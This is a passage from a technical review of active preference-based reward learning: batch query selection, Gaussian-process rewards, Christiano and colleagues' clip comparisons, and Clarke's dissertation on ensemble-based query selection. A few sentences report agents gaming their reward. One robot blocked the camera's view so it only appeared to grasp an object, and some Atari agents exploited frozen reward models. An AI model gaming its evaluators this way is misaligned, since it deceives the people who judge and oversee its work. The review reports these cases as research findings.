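Bıyık also ran a study with a real robot arm, which participants controlled from a keyboard. Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot significantly better at the task after the training with comparisons and preferred that method, though there was no evidence that it was easier. Again, the study didn't include training with random questions, so it supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't test how to choose the comparisons.

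### Batches of questions and the time between them

Choosing each question separately can be slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured how long the software took per question when it chose questions one at a time and when it chose them in batches of ten. The 2024 work repeated the measurement on most of the same tasks, using information gain instead of volume removal.

| Simulated task | Volume removal, one at a time | Volume removal, batches of ten | Information gain, one at a time | Information gain, batches of ten |
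|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5–6 s | 36 s | about 3 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 s | 4 s | 69 s | about 3 s |
| Swimming robot | 189 s | 4 s | 146 s | about 3 s |
| Throwing an object into a basket | 149 s | 4 s | 46 s | about 3 s |

A user who waited 146 seconds for each of the swimming robot's 60 questions would wait almost two and a half hours in total. Batches reduce this to about three minutes. They also let several people answer at once, if they all want the same thing from the robot.

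The ten questions that are individually most informative are often nearly identical, so once the user has answered one, the other nine add little. Checking every combination to find the best one isn't feasible either, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to pick ten questions from 200.

Bıyık and Sadigh's best solution was successive elimination. The software starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions, finds the two that are most alike, and drops the less informative one. It repeats this until ten are left.

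The 2024 method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. For two questions with information gains *q*₁ and *q*₂ and a similarity *s* between 0 and 1, the model's score is *q*₁²*q*₂²(1 − *s*²). Suppose the batch already contains one question and there are two candidates for the next. The first would gain 0.5 bits and has a similarity of 0.9 to the question in the batch, while the second would gain 0.3 bits and has a similarity of 0.1. Leaving out the factor they share, they score 0.05 and 0.09, so the software picks the second, which is less informative but more distinctive. It repeats this step until the batch is full.

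The researchers tested these methods on 100 simulated users per task, all of whom answered without mistakes. The determinantal method learned the weights fastest on four of the five tasks, and successive elimination was best on the spacecraft task. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions generally did worst.

In theory, batches should need more questions than one-at-a-time selection, because the software can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. Bıyık and Sadigh found this in a simple artificial system, where choosing questions one at a time worked best, followed by batches and then random questions. On the spacecraft and throwing tasks, however, one-at-a-time selection did poorly. The software had to construct each pair from scratch and its search got stuck, whereas the batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs. The two approaches therefore differed in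 how they searched for pairs as well as in batch size. This also affects the timings, although the researchers argue that one-at-a-time selection would be slow even with a ready-made pool, because the software would have to rescore the pool and redraw its 1,000 weight vectors after every answer.

Ten people then each answered 150 questions on the driving task and 150 on the throwing task, in batches chosen by successive elimination. The software had learned to drive safely and sensibly after about 70 answers, and to make reasonable throws after about 100. The researchers judged this by inspecting the resulting behaviour, and they did not ask these users any random questions for comparison. The learned weights reflected differences between users. Most wanted similar driving, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that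 were acceptable for the sake of speed. On the throwing task, users preferred different baskets.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can't express a preference for a moderate amount of something, such as speed, because a positive weight makes faster always better and a negative weight does the opposite. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it assumes only that trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. An answer about one trajectory therefore also shifts the estimates for similar ones. The software still chooses questions by information gain, and the researchers proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the lowest possible score under their formula.

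In a test of the method, a robot arm played a version of mini-golf. Ten users each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. If it scored shots by a weighted sum of speed and angle, the best shot would always be at one of the extremes, so the robot could never learn to aim for a target in the middle.

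Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test. At the end, they watched the best shot according to each method and rated it from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
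| Weighted sum | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

This study compares chosen and random questions with real people, using the same reward model for both. Choosing the questions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and the shot's rating by 1.8 points, and both differences were statistically significant. However, the test had only 50 answers in all, so 12 points amounts to about six answers. The reward model mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. Chosen questions with a weighted sum predicted no better than random questions with a Gaussian process, and produced a lower-rated shot.

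Chosen questions also did better than random ones in simulations of three other tasks, but the result depended on the test set. Most trajectories made of random actions are dull. The car creeps back and forth, or the throwing robot misses the object. The researchers therefore tested on a varied set of trajectories. They warn that with an unfiltered test set, random questions could look just as good or better, because they mostly cover the same dull behaviour as that test set.

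The method is also slow. In a longer version of the work, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues report that choosing one question took 82 to 84 seconds, while picking one at random took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If an answer takes five seconds, as it did for some of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a user could answer about 17 random questions in the time it takes to choose and answer one selected question. In the earlier theoretical examples with noisy answers, selection reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of only 2.5 to 10, so a slow selection rule can lengthen the session even when it reduces the number of answers. If choosing a question takes 3 seconds, as it does with batches, selection only has to reduce the number of answers by a factor of 1.6 to break even.

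### Learning what to do instead of the exact weights

A robot doesn't always need to learn the whole reward function. To find the most comfortable walking pattern for someone in a powered exoskeleton, for example, it doesn't need to learn which of two uncomfortable patterns is worse. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a variation in which one trajectory in each pair is always the current favourite, as in APRIL, and the software uses information gain to choose the other. Because the software had to choose only one trajectory, it took 0.12 seconds per question.

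The experiments measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's chosen trajectory is than the best one available. On the driving task, the variation reduced regret fastest at first, but the full method overtook it after more questions, possibly because the variation sometimes ignored regions that looked bad but contained the best trajectory. On the swimming robot, the variation stayed ahead for all 200 questions, and on the throwing task the two differed little. As expected, the variation was worse at predicting preferences between trajectories in general.

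Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues generalized the underlying idea in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). Suppose a table-wiping robot can wipe only slowly, at medium speed or quickly, and medium speed is best for every weight on cleanliness between 0.3 and 0.6. Once earlier answers have placed the weight in that range, more questions would refine it without changing what the robot does, but a robot that chooses questions by information gain would keep asking them. In their method, the designer first defines when two rewards count as similar, for instance when they produce the same ranking of the available behaviours. The software then favours questions whose answers should leave only rewards that are similar in this sense. The method outperformed information gain in an artificial problem, on an assistive robot that had to transfer what it learned to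 a new setting, and on language data.

The risk lies in how similarity is defined. If the owner later adds a very slow, thorough setting, the robot may have to determine whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.6 after all.

### Surviving wrong answers

In the Bayesian methods, a wrong answer lowers the probability assigned to the true weights, but later answers can correct the error. Methods that eliminate hypotheses outright can't correct it this way. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an elimination method that tolerates wrong answers and also works when the reward model is a neural network.

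The software keeps a set of possible reward functions and draws a sample from it. It asks the user only about pairs of trajectories that the sampled functions rank differently, so either answer will rule out at least one function. After a batch of answers, each function gets one vote for every answer it matches. In the basic version, a function must match every answer in the batch to stay in the set.

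If every answer is correct, the true reward is never ruled out. The number of answers needed for an error rate of *ε* then grows roughly with log(1/*ε*), as with halving. It also grows with the complexity of the reward model, which is very large for a neural network, so the formula is a better guide to the rate of learning than to how many questions a real user would have to answer.

In the basic version, a single wrong answer makes the software permanently discard the true reward, because the true reward disagrees with that answer. Xie and colleagues set a limit in advance on the share of wrong answers in a batch. With a batch of ten and a limit of 20%, the software keeps any reward function that agrees with at least eight answers, so the true reward survives if the user makes no more than two mistakes. However, each batch eliminates fewer wrong functions, so learning takes more questions.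 The limit is also a guess, and if the user makes three mistakes in a batch, the software still discards the true reward.

In simulations of walking, turning objects in a robot hand and standard control problems, the method matched or outperformed existing ones when all the answers were correct, and did much better than they did when many were wrong.

### The designer's part in the saving

The main objection to these low question counts is that they leave out the designer's work. In the driving study, the software needed only 70 answers because someone had already decided that four features were enough to describe good driving and written code to calculate them. Bıyık and colleagues call the usual assumption of a weighted sum of hand-made features very limiting. To use a weighted sum for mini-golf, the designer would need something like a separate feature for the distance to each of the eight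 targets, and would have to know where they all were.

One reply is that the work only has to be done once. The same four driving features served all ten users despite their different preferences, and a manufacturer could spread the cost over many customers. APReL, a Python library that Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh released in 2022, reduces the work further. It provides ready-made methods for active preference learning, including the batch methods, and lets developers switch between selection rules, but they still have to supply the features for their own task. Shared features also help only if they cover what each user cares about, such as the noise that bothered the table-wiping robot's owner. Some robots, though, can also learn from spoken or written feedback.

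More flexible reward models reduce the need for careful feature design. With a Gaussian process, speed and angle were enough for mini-golf, and the driving and throwing features didn't need the fine-tuning that earlier work with weighted sums had required. But Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to design features, because the method becomes slow when there are many. For the swimming robot, they used ten raw measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of designed features. When the simulated user's true reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the Gaussian process did worse than a weighted-sum model and was still improving after 200 questions.

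Software can also find the features itself. APRIL did this by clustering sensor readings, which required no knowledge of the task. But clustering can produce many features, and active selection lost its advantage over random selection as the number of dimensions grew. Neural networks can learn features directly from raw data such as pixels, but Bıyık and colleagues estimate that they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Xie and colleagues' method allows active elimination with such networks, and its simulated tasks are more complex than driving past one car. However, the best evidence so far for a robot limited to 100 questions with a single user comes from tasks that a designer had already reduced to between two and six features.

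## Atari games and simulated robots trained on contractors' comparisons of short clips

Somebody had to reduce driving and mini-golf to a few features before users could teach a robot either task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided that step by using a neural network as the reward model, with a simulated robot's raw observations or an Atari game's pixels as input. It needed more labels, about 700 per robot and 5,500 per game, whereas each of Bıyık and Sadigh's users answered 150 questions per task.

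"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," by Christiano and colleagues, began the large-scale use of human comparisons to train agents, and RLHF descends from it. Two of the paper's three peer reviewers saw only a small step beyond earlier preference learning. The systems themselves are now mainly of historical interest, since the robots' reward model had two layers of 64 units and each Atari agent trained on a single graphics card. The most useful part today is a set of experiments that removed one component at a time, including the rule for choosing which clips to compare.

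### Three processes running at once

The researchers trained the agent, collected labels and fitted the reward model in parallel. The reward could therefore change while the agent was training on it, so they chose learning algorithms that cope well with such changes.

Labelling began with clips of an untrained agent moving at random, which made up a quarter of the robot comparisons and the first 500 Atari comparisons. The researchers then asked for comparisons less and less often. In the Atari runs, which lasted 50 million steps, the rate had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to a tenth of its starting value after 45 million. This gave the agent a usable reward model early on and kept some labels for situations that only a better agent would reach. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that answers about new behaviour had enough influence.

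The researchers removed other clues to the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. They replaced this ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels. In the games, they blacked out the score.

In an Atari run, labellers saw about 0.55% of the agent's training steps. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps or about five hours of footage. The agent trained for 50 million steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch.

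### The contractors' task

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the labelling screen, with two clips side by side and four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell.

Contractors sometimes choose the wrong clip by mistake even when the other is obviously better, and the assumed 10% chance of a random answer reduces the effect of these mistakes on the reward model. Suppose the reward model predicts a 99.9% chance that the contractor prefers clip A, but the contractor presses the wrong key. That answer would add 6.9 to the loss without the assumption, and training would distort the reward model to fit it. The assumption limits the loss from any single answer to 3.0.

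In place of a programmed reward, the method used contractors who applied a written description of good behavior rather than their own tastes. They had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, along with an explanation of what counted as better. For the one-legged Hopper robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. For the game Seaquest, shooting fish and picking up divers were good, while running out of air was very bad. Contractors also had to play each game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips can be hard to follow for someone who has never played.

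### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The best-known example of learning from large numbers of comparisons was an active method. Its reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the networks' rescaled outputs. The networks should agree when the labels are enough to settle a question, but otherwise their predictions should depend on which labels each one happened to get.

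To choose questions, the software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed. According to the published version of Christiano and colleagues' paper, these came from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicted which clip the labeller would prefer, and the software kept the pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance. Here are four invented pairs, with each network's predicted chance that the labeller picks clip A:

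| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 97% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 0.0003 |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 0.080 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.107 |

The rule picks the bottom pair first and the top pair last, although both have an average prediction of 50%. It is therefore designed to avoid pairs for which all the networks predict about 50%. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short public account of the work, describes the rule more loosely, as selecting pairs for feedback where the system is most uncertain about which is better, a description that would also fit the top pair.

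Three networks provide only a rough measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. Variants of the rule are still in use. *UBP2* (2026) scores candidate pairs by the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions plus the average prediction for the first clip, so it favours pairs in which that clip is likely to be preferred.

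### Results on robots and games

In the main experiments, either a person, usually a contractor, or a program compared the clips. The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, which the agent never saw. As a baseline, other agents trained directly on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as the program's labels to equally effective, but on the four-legged Ant they were significantly better. The people had been told to prioritize standing upright, which helped the Ant learn to walk more than the true reward's small bonus for staying upright did.

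With 1,400 of the program's labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. One reviewer was unconvinced, because the program's answers contain no information that isn't in the true reward. The published version adds that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration may explain the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that comparisons are better than a known reward function.

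The seven Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 of the program's labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on the program's labels eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched the agents trained on the true score.

Each game also had one run with 5,500 human labels. The results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of the program's error-free labels. They were often comparable to results from 40% fewer of the program's labels (about 3,300). Christiano and colleagues suspected that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, judged differently from others working on the same run, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated labels on a few stages of training.

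Qbert and Enduro were exceptions to this pattern. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm.

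In these comparisons between people and the program, the human result for each task comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Contractors' labels weren't tested on two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah, because one of the researchers labelled those.

### Behaviour with no reward function

Comparisons are most useful when there is no reward function to start from. The researchers trained Hopper to do backflips and land upright using 900 queries, which took less than an hour to label. They trained the two-legged Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg using 800 queries, also labelled in under an hour. With about 1,300 queries, they trained an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

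The backflip agent practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The comparison is a fair but small test of the method's purpose. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

A labeller can judge only what the clip shows. OpenAI reports that a robot learning to grasp something instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help labellers judge depth.

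### Disagreement against random selection

Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule by replacing it with random selection, using 700 of the program's labels for each robot and 5,500 for each game. Choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) reports that the rule improved performance on some tasks and made no significant difference or did harm on others, and investigates why.

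Noisy answers can't explain the result, because the program never made a mistake. Mussmann and Liang's analysis suggests that selection saves most when labels contain few errors, so conditions favoured the rule. But random selection may have been a stronger baseline than it sounds, because its questions were also about the agent's own behaviour during training and so covered new situations as the agent reached them.

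A related test replaced the three networks with one. It also had to select questions at random, since a single network provides no disagreement to measure. The test therefore differs from the full method in two ways, and only a comparison with the random-selection runs isolates the benefit of averaging three networks.

Ibarz and colleagues later replaced the ensemble with a single network and the selection rule with random choice of clips. Their agents, which started from demonstrations, beat pure imitation of those demonstrations in eight of nine Atari games.

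A more recent result supports active selection slightly more. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah for two teachers with conflicting aims, one wanting speed and the other wanting to save energy. Their software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and used a related rule to pick the most uncertain. This was consistently but modestly better than random selection, which achieved most of the same performance without an ensemble or extra computation.

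### Labels throughout training or all at the start

Timing made a clearer difference. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, while the agent was still moving at random, and then trained it with the resulting reward model. Performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early labels, and it sometimes greatly overrated situations that no labeller had judged.

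Agents can still exploit a better reward model if it is no longer updated. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs with 6,800 labels, stopped updating them, and trained new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than collecting labels during training in any of the nine games, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. When labelling continued during training, people could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

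Asking labellers about the agent's current behaviour is a way to choose useful questions without estimating uncertainty. However, labellers must be available throughout training, which is harder to arrange than a single labelling session.

### Single frames, clips and whole trajectories

Christiano and colleagues also shortened the clips to a single step on the robot tasks. Performance changed greatly, and they estimated that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. They didn't run this test on the games, where the reward model needs four consecutive frames.

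Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the researchers chose the length based on the labellers' time. A person needs a moment to understand any scene, and in early trials, cutting clips below one or two seconds barely reduced the time per answer. For longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range. On the robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps and took a labeller little more time to judge than a single frame.

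In Adikari and colleagues' experiments, clip length also mattered more than the choice of pairs. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on clips of 1 and 35 steps learned faster at first but then stopped improving, and agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them. A simulated teacher answered the queries, so the advantage can't have come from people finding longer clips easier to understand. However, the test held the number of queries fixed, and longer clips show more behaviour per query.

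Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, held the amount of footage fixed instead, and derived a limit on the error in estimating how good an agent's behaviour is. Let the labeller watch *N* steps in total, in clips of *L* steps. With probability 1 − *δ*, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here *γ* is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The formula assumes that labellers judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends, and *ν* is the largest error in that expectation.

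Longer clips increase the first term, because the same footage yields fewer of them. Making clips four times as long doubles this term. Longer clips reduce the second term, because the labeller sees more and has to guess less. If *γ* is 0.95, the second term is *ν* for a single step, 38% of *ν* for 20 steps and 8% for 50. More footage reduces only the first term, so the best clip length should grow with the footage budget.

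Assmus and colleagues found this pattern on a simulated cheetah, testing clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six budgets. They also compared their method with three that use whole trajectories. On each of the three robots, at least one of their clip lengths gave the best results for the longest attempts. However, the methods differ in more than clip length, and a simulated labeller answered each question 50 times. The formula also counts only the amount of footage. If people need a moment to understand each new clip, as Christiano and colleagues found, very short clips take more of their time than the formula implies.

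Short clips are still common. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labelled 1.5-second clips of robot arms, with 100 labels per run in one experiment.

### Scores in place of comparisons

In the last of these tests, the program reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of choosing between two. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information. The size of the rewards varied a lot, which made scores hard for a network to predict. With comparisons, the network only had to score the better clip higher.

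In the games, the software kept little more than the sign of each reward, which removed the problem of scale. Scores and comparisons then gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better across the games.

The program in this test gave perfect scores, so the test left out the main reason for asking people to compare clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores, especially on the robot tasks. With human scores, comparisons would probably have had a larger advantage on those tasks.

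### The cost of an answer

At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a contractor can give 700 labels in about 35 to 60 minutes. For an Atari run, Christiano and colleagues estimated five hours of work for 5,000 labels, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. The day of computing for the same run cost about $25.

They concluded that further reducing the number of labels would bring diminishing returns. Halving the number of labels would lower the total cost from $61 to $43, and a fivefold reduction would lower it to about $32, before adding the cost of the computation needed to select queries. These figures also exclude recruitment, supervision and failed runs.

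Leike and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the study, wrote that the number of comparisons would have to fall for real-world problems. The two views are compatible because the low cost depended on easy questions. If each of the 5,000 answers took a minute from an expert who charged $100 an hour, the labels would cost more than $8,000, and a good selection rule would be worth using even if it required a lot of computation.

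The study used far more comparisons than earlier work, but human time did not rise in proportion because the clips were short. Christiano and colleagues estimate that judging a whole trajectory, as Akrour and colleagues' method requires, takes about ten times as long as judging a clip. This estimate does not measure how much time clips save on the same task, because the tasks were very different and a program answered the 15 questions in APRIL's experiments.

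In more recent work by Adikari and colleagues, two of the researchers each answered 200 questions about 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per question, including any pauses within the sessions. They knew the task and method well, so other people might take longer.

Demonstrations reduced the labelling needed more reliably than selection did. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, an agent that started from demonstrations did better with 1,100 labels than one without them did with 6,800. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Random exploration almost never produced behaviour worth preferring, so any selection rule would have had almost no useful pairs to choose from.

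## A 2019 test of why choosing queries by uncertainty did not beat chance

In a 2019 master's dissertation at Oxford, Clarke tested seven possible explanations for why choosing clips by ensemble disagreement had not reliably beaten random selection in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Clarke's tasks were small (balancing a pole on a cart, and crossing a grid of 16 squares), but their size made it possible to repeat most of the cart experiments 20 times. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the labels.

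### Seven possible explanations

1. The reward model keeps training from where it left off instead of starting afresh after each batch of labels. It has then trained longest on the oldest labels, so it may still look uncertain about behaviour that newer labels have already covered.
2. The software chooses too many pairs at once, and many of them ask nearly the same thing. Christiano and colleagues used batches of up to 500.
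3. The selection rule is a poor one.
4. An ensemble is the wrong way to measure uncertainty.
5. The uncertainty estimates are bad whatever the method, because of poor settings, a programming error, or the nature of comparisons. If the labeller prefers A to B, for example, learning that B beats C also settles A against C, but a rule that scores each pair separately ignores this.
6. The task is so easy that random selection finishes the job before the uncertainty estimates become useful.
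7. The agent rarely does anything informative, so the candidate pool contains few pairs worth asking about.

In each round of the experiments, the software drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needed, and a selection rule picked the ones to label. The reward model, usually an ensemble of five networks, trained on the labels collected so far, and an agent then trained on the reward model's scores.

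### Retraining and batch size

In the cart task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is one point per step, which would give all clips of the same length the same total. The labelling program therefore penalised steps in which the pole fell or the cart ran too far from the centre. Clarke counted how many labels an agent needed to reach the standard score for solving the task.

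In the first attempt, averaged over 40 runs, active selection was again not significantly better than random. Clarke then compared a reward model retrained from scratch after every five labels with one that continued training. Over 20 runs, retraining from scratch reduced the number of labels needed for both random selection and selection by information gain. The two still performed about equally, so the lack of retraining did not explain why active selection had failed to help.

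Batch size seemed more promising. When the software chose pairs by information gain, agents needed fewer labels if it picked one pair at a time and retrained the reward model after each label than if it picked ten pairs at once. Clarke ran the ten-pair version 20 times and the one-pair version six times, and called the result good evidence that large batches waste labels. However, the test didn't include random selection, which might also have benefited from retraining after every label.

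*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) explains that the waste comes from adding up scores that overlap. In the earlier example of two equally likely hypotheses that predict 90% and 10%, one answer provides 0.53 bits. If the pool contains a second copy of the pair, adding the two scores gives 1.06 bits, although learning which hypothesis is right provides only one bit. Two independent answers would together provide 0.74 bits.

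Kirsch and colleagues instead calculated the information in the whole batch, adding one item at a time and counting only what it contributed beyond the items already chosen. On images of handwritten digits, in batches of ten, this cut the median number of labels needed for 95% accuracy from 250 to 200. On a harder set of letters and digits, scoring the batch as a whole beat random selection, but adding up separate scores did not.

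Choosing one pair at a time avoids the overlap but requires retraining the reward model after every answer. In most of the later experiments, Clarke chose pairs this way but trained the agent only after several labels, because training the agent took much longer than retraining the reward model.

### Four selection rules and two measures of uncertainty

An earlier result gave good reason to suspect the selection rule. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, had compared four rules on handwritten digits. To reach 5% error, random selection needed 835 labelled images and information gain needed 335. The standard deviation of the predictions, the measure Christiano and colleagues used, needed 695, only a sixth fewer than random selection.

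Clarke tested the same four rules on the cart. They score pairs differently, as two invented examples with three networks show:

| Selection rule | All three networks predict 50% | Networks predict 90%, 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Variation ratio (1 minus the chance of the likelier answer) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 0 | 0.28 |
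| Information gain | 0 | 0.27 bits |

Entropy and the variation ratio both rank the first pair higher, though it may be a tie, while standard deviation and information gain rank the second higher because the networks disagree on it. With only two possible answers, entropy and the variation ratio always rank pairs in the same order, since both depend only on how close the average prediction is to 50%, so only three of the four rules were distinct.

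Clarke also tried a second measure of uncertainty, called dropout. It switches off a random part of a single network for each prediction, and the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain the network is. Over 20 runs of each version, no combination of rule and uncertainty measure was significantly better than random selection on this task.

### A pool full of copies

The next experiment tested whether the uncertainty estimates contained any useful information. In each round, the software drew 50 pairs, added 50 copies of one of them, and then chose five pairs for labelling, one at a time. Labelling the same pair twice added no information, because the labelling program always gave that pair the same answer.

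Five random picks from this pool contain only about 3.4 different pairs on average, so roughly a third of the labels are wasted on copies. Selecting queries by information gain should avoid this, since the score of every copy should drop once the reward model has trained on the first answer.

The results matched this reasoning. Over 20 runs, agents trained with information gain needed about as many labels as with the normal pool, while random selection became much worse. The estimates were therefore good enough for detecting a question the program had already answered, and a serious programming error was unlikely.

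Selecting queries helps when much of the pool is redundant. The pool in this experiment was an extreme case, though, and a simple filter for duplicates would have solved the problem without estimating uncertainty. Real clips are more likely to be near-copies than exact ones, for instance when a robot spends most of its time lying on the floor.

Kirsch and colleagues, whose work inspired the experiment, got the opposite result with a similar set-up. They made a dataset with three slightly different versions of each digit and chose images in batches of ten. Choosing by information gain did worse than choosing at random, because the software picked several versions of the same image before it had learned from any of them. Copies in the pool can therefore make active selection look very good or very bad, depending on how often the model retrains.

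### The cold start

By this stage, after better tuning and more frequent testing, agents could solve the cart task with about 30 labels. Clarke suspected that this was too few for active selection to help. A neural network has to learn its uncertainty estimates, and after a handful of labels they are mostly noise. Random selection doesn't need these estimates. In Gal and colleagues' digit experiment, Clarke saw no significant difference between information gain and random selection before the 50th label.

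The pool with copies gave another sign that the estimates were poor. Once one copy had a label, about half of the pool could provide no new information, so the average information gain should have been lower than in the normal pool. Instead, it was higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.06, averaged over four runs.

Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that better uncertainty estimates would not fully solve it, because uncertain examples are the wrong ones to start with. Suppose 80% of the examples are easy, and the hard 20% need ten times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. In a simple model where errors fall exponentially, the first five or so labels reduce the total error most if they go to easy examples. After that, labels for hard examples help more.

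For small budgets, Hacohen and colleagues therefore sort the images into groups and label a typical image from each. With ten labels chosen this way, a classifier that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on a standard ten-category test, far better than with ten random labels. They tested images rather than preferences, but a robot that can ask only a few questions could take a similar approach, asking about typical behaviour first and uncertain cases later.

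Some methods avoid a cold start. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf study, query selection already helped after 15 answers. The reward model was a Gaussian process, which has a sensible measure of uncertainty before the first answer. Neural networks lack this advantage, though they remove the need for designed features.

### Two gridworlds

Clarke then looked for a task in which active selection would help. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal. With nothing else on the grid, 17% of the clips from an agent moving at random included the goal, so random pairs were often informative. As expected, active selection did not beat random selection. This was a single run, so it adds little to the cart results.

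The second grid had a square of lava next to the goal, with a 1-point penalty for entering it. Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step. About 95% of a random agent's clips then had no reward or penalty, 4% ended in the lava, and 1% reached the goal. In about 90% of random pairs, neither clip had a reward or penalty, and only about 2% of pairs included the goal.

Here, agents did need fewer labels with information gain than with random selection, averaged over three runs. Standard deviation also worked well, and the variation ratio did significantly worse than standard deviation. This fits the table above, since the variation ratio doesn't distinguish ties from disagreements, and this grid produced many ties. Choosing ten pairs at once again made information gain less effective.

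The dissertation concludes that active selection should beat random selection if the task meets two conditions:

- A good reward model needs more than a small number of labels, so that the uncertainty estimates have time to become useful.
- The agent produces informative behaviour often enough for some of it to reach the candidate pool.

The lava grid illustrates the second condition. A pool of 50 pairs contains about one that includes the goal. A good rule can find that pair, while five random picks would include it only one time in ten. If the goal were a hundred times rarer, the pool would almost never contain such a pair for the rule to find. Selection is therefore most useful when informative behaviour is uncommon but not extremely rare.

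These conditions explain Clarke's own results better than they explain the 2017 results. Christiano and colleagues used hundreds of labels per robot and thousands per game, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain their mixed results. Large batches and continued training of the same reward model are still plausible causes, but Clarke did not test either on those robots or games.

Clarke also doubted whether the findings would carry over to more complicated tasks, and regretted using such a sparse reward in the grids. A person comparing two clips would probably prefer the one in which the agent moved towards the goal, even if it didn't reach it. Far fewer pairs would then be ties, so random selection would waste fewer labels.

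### Questions about what the agent does now

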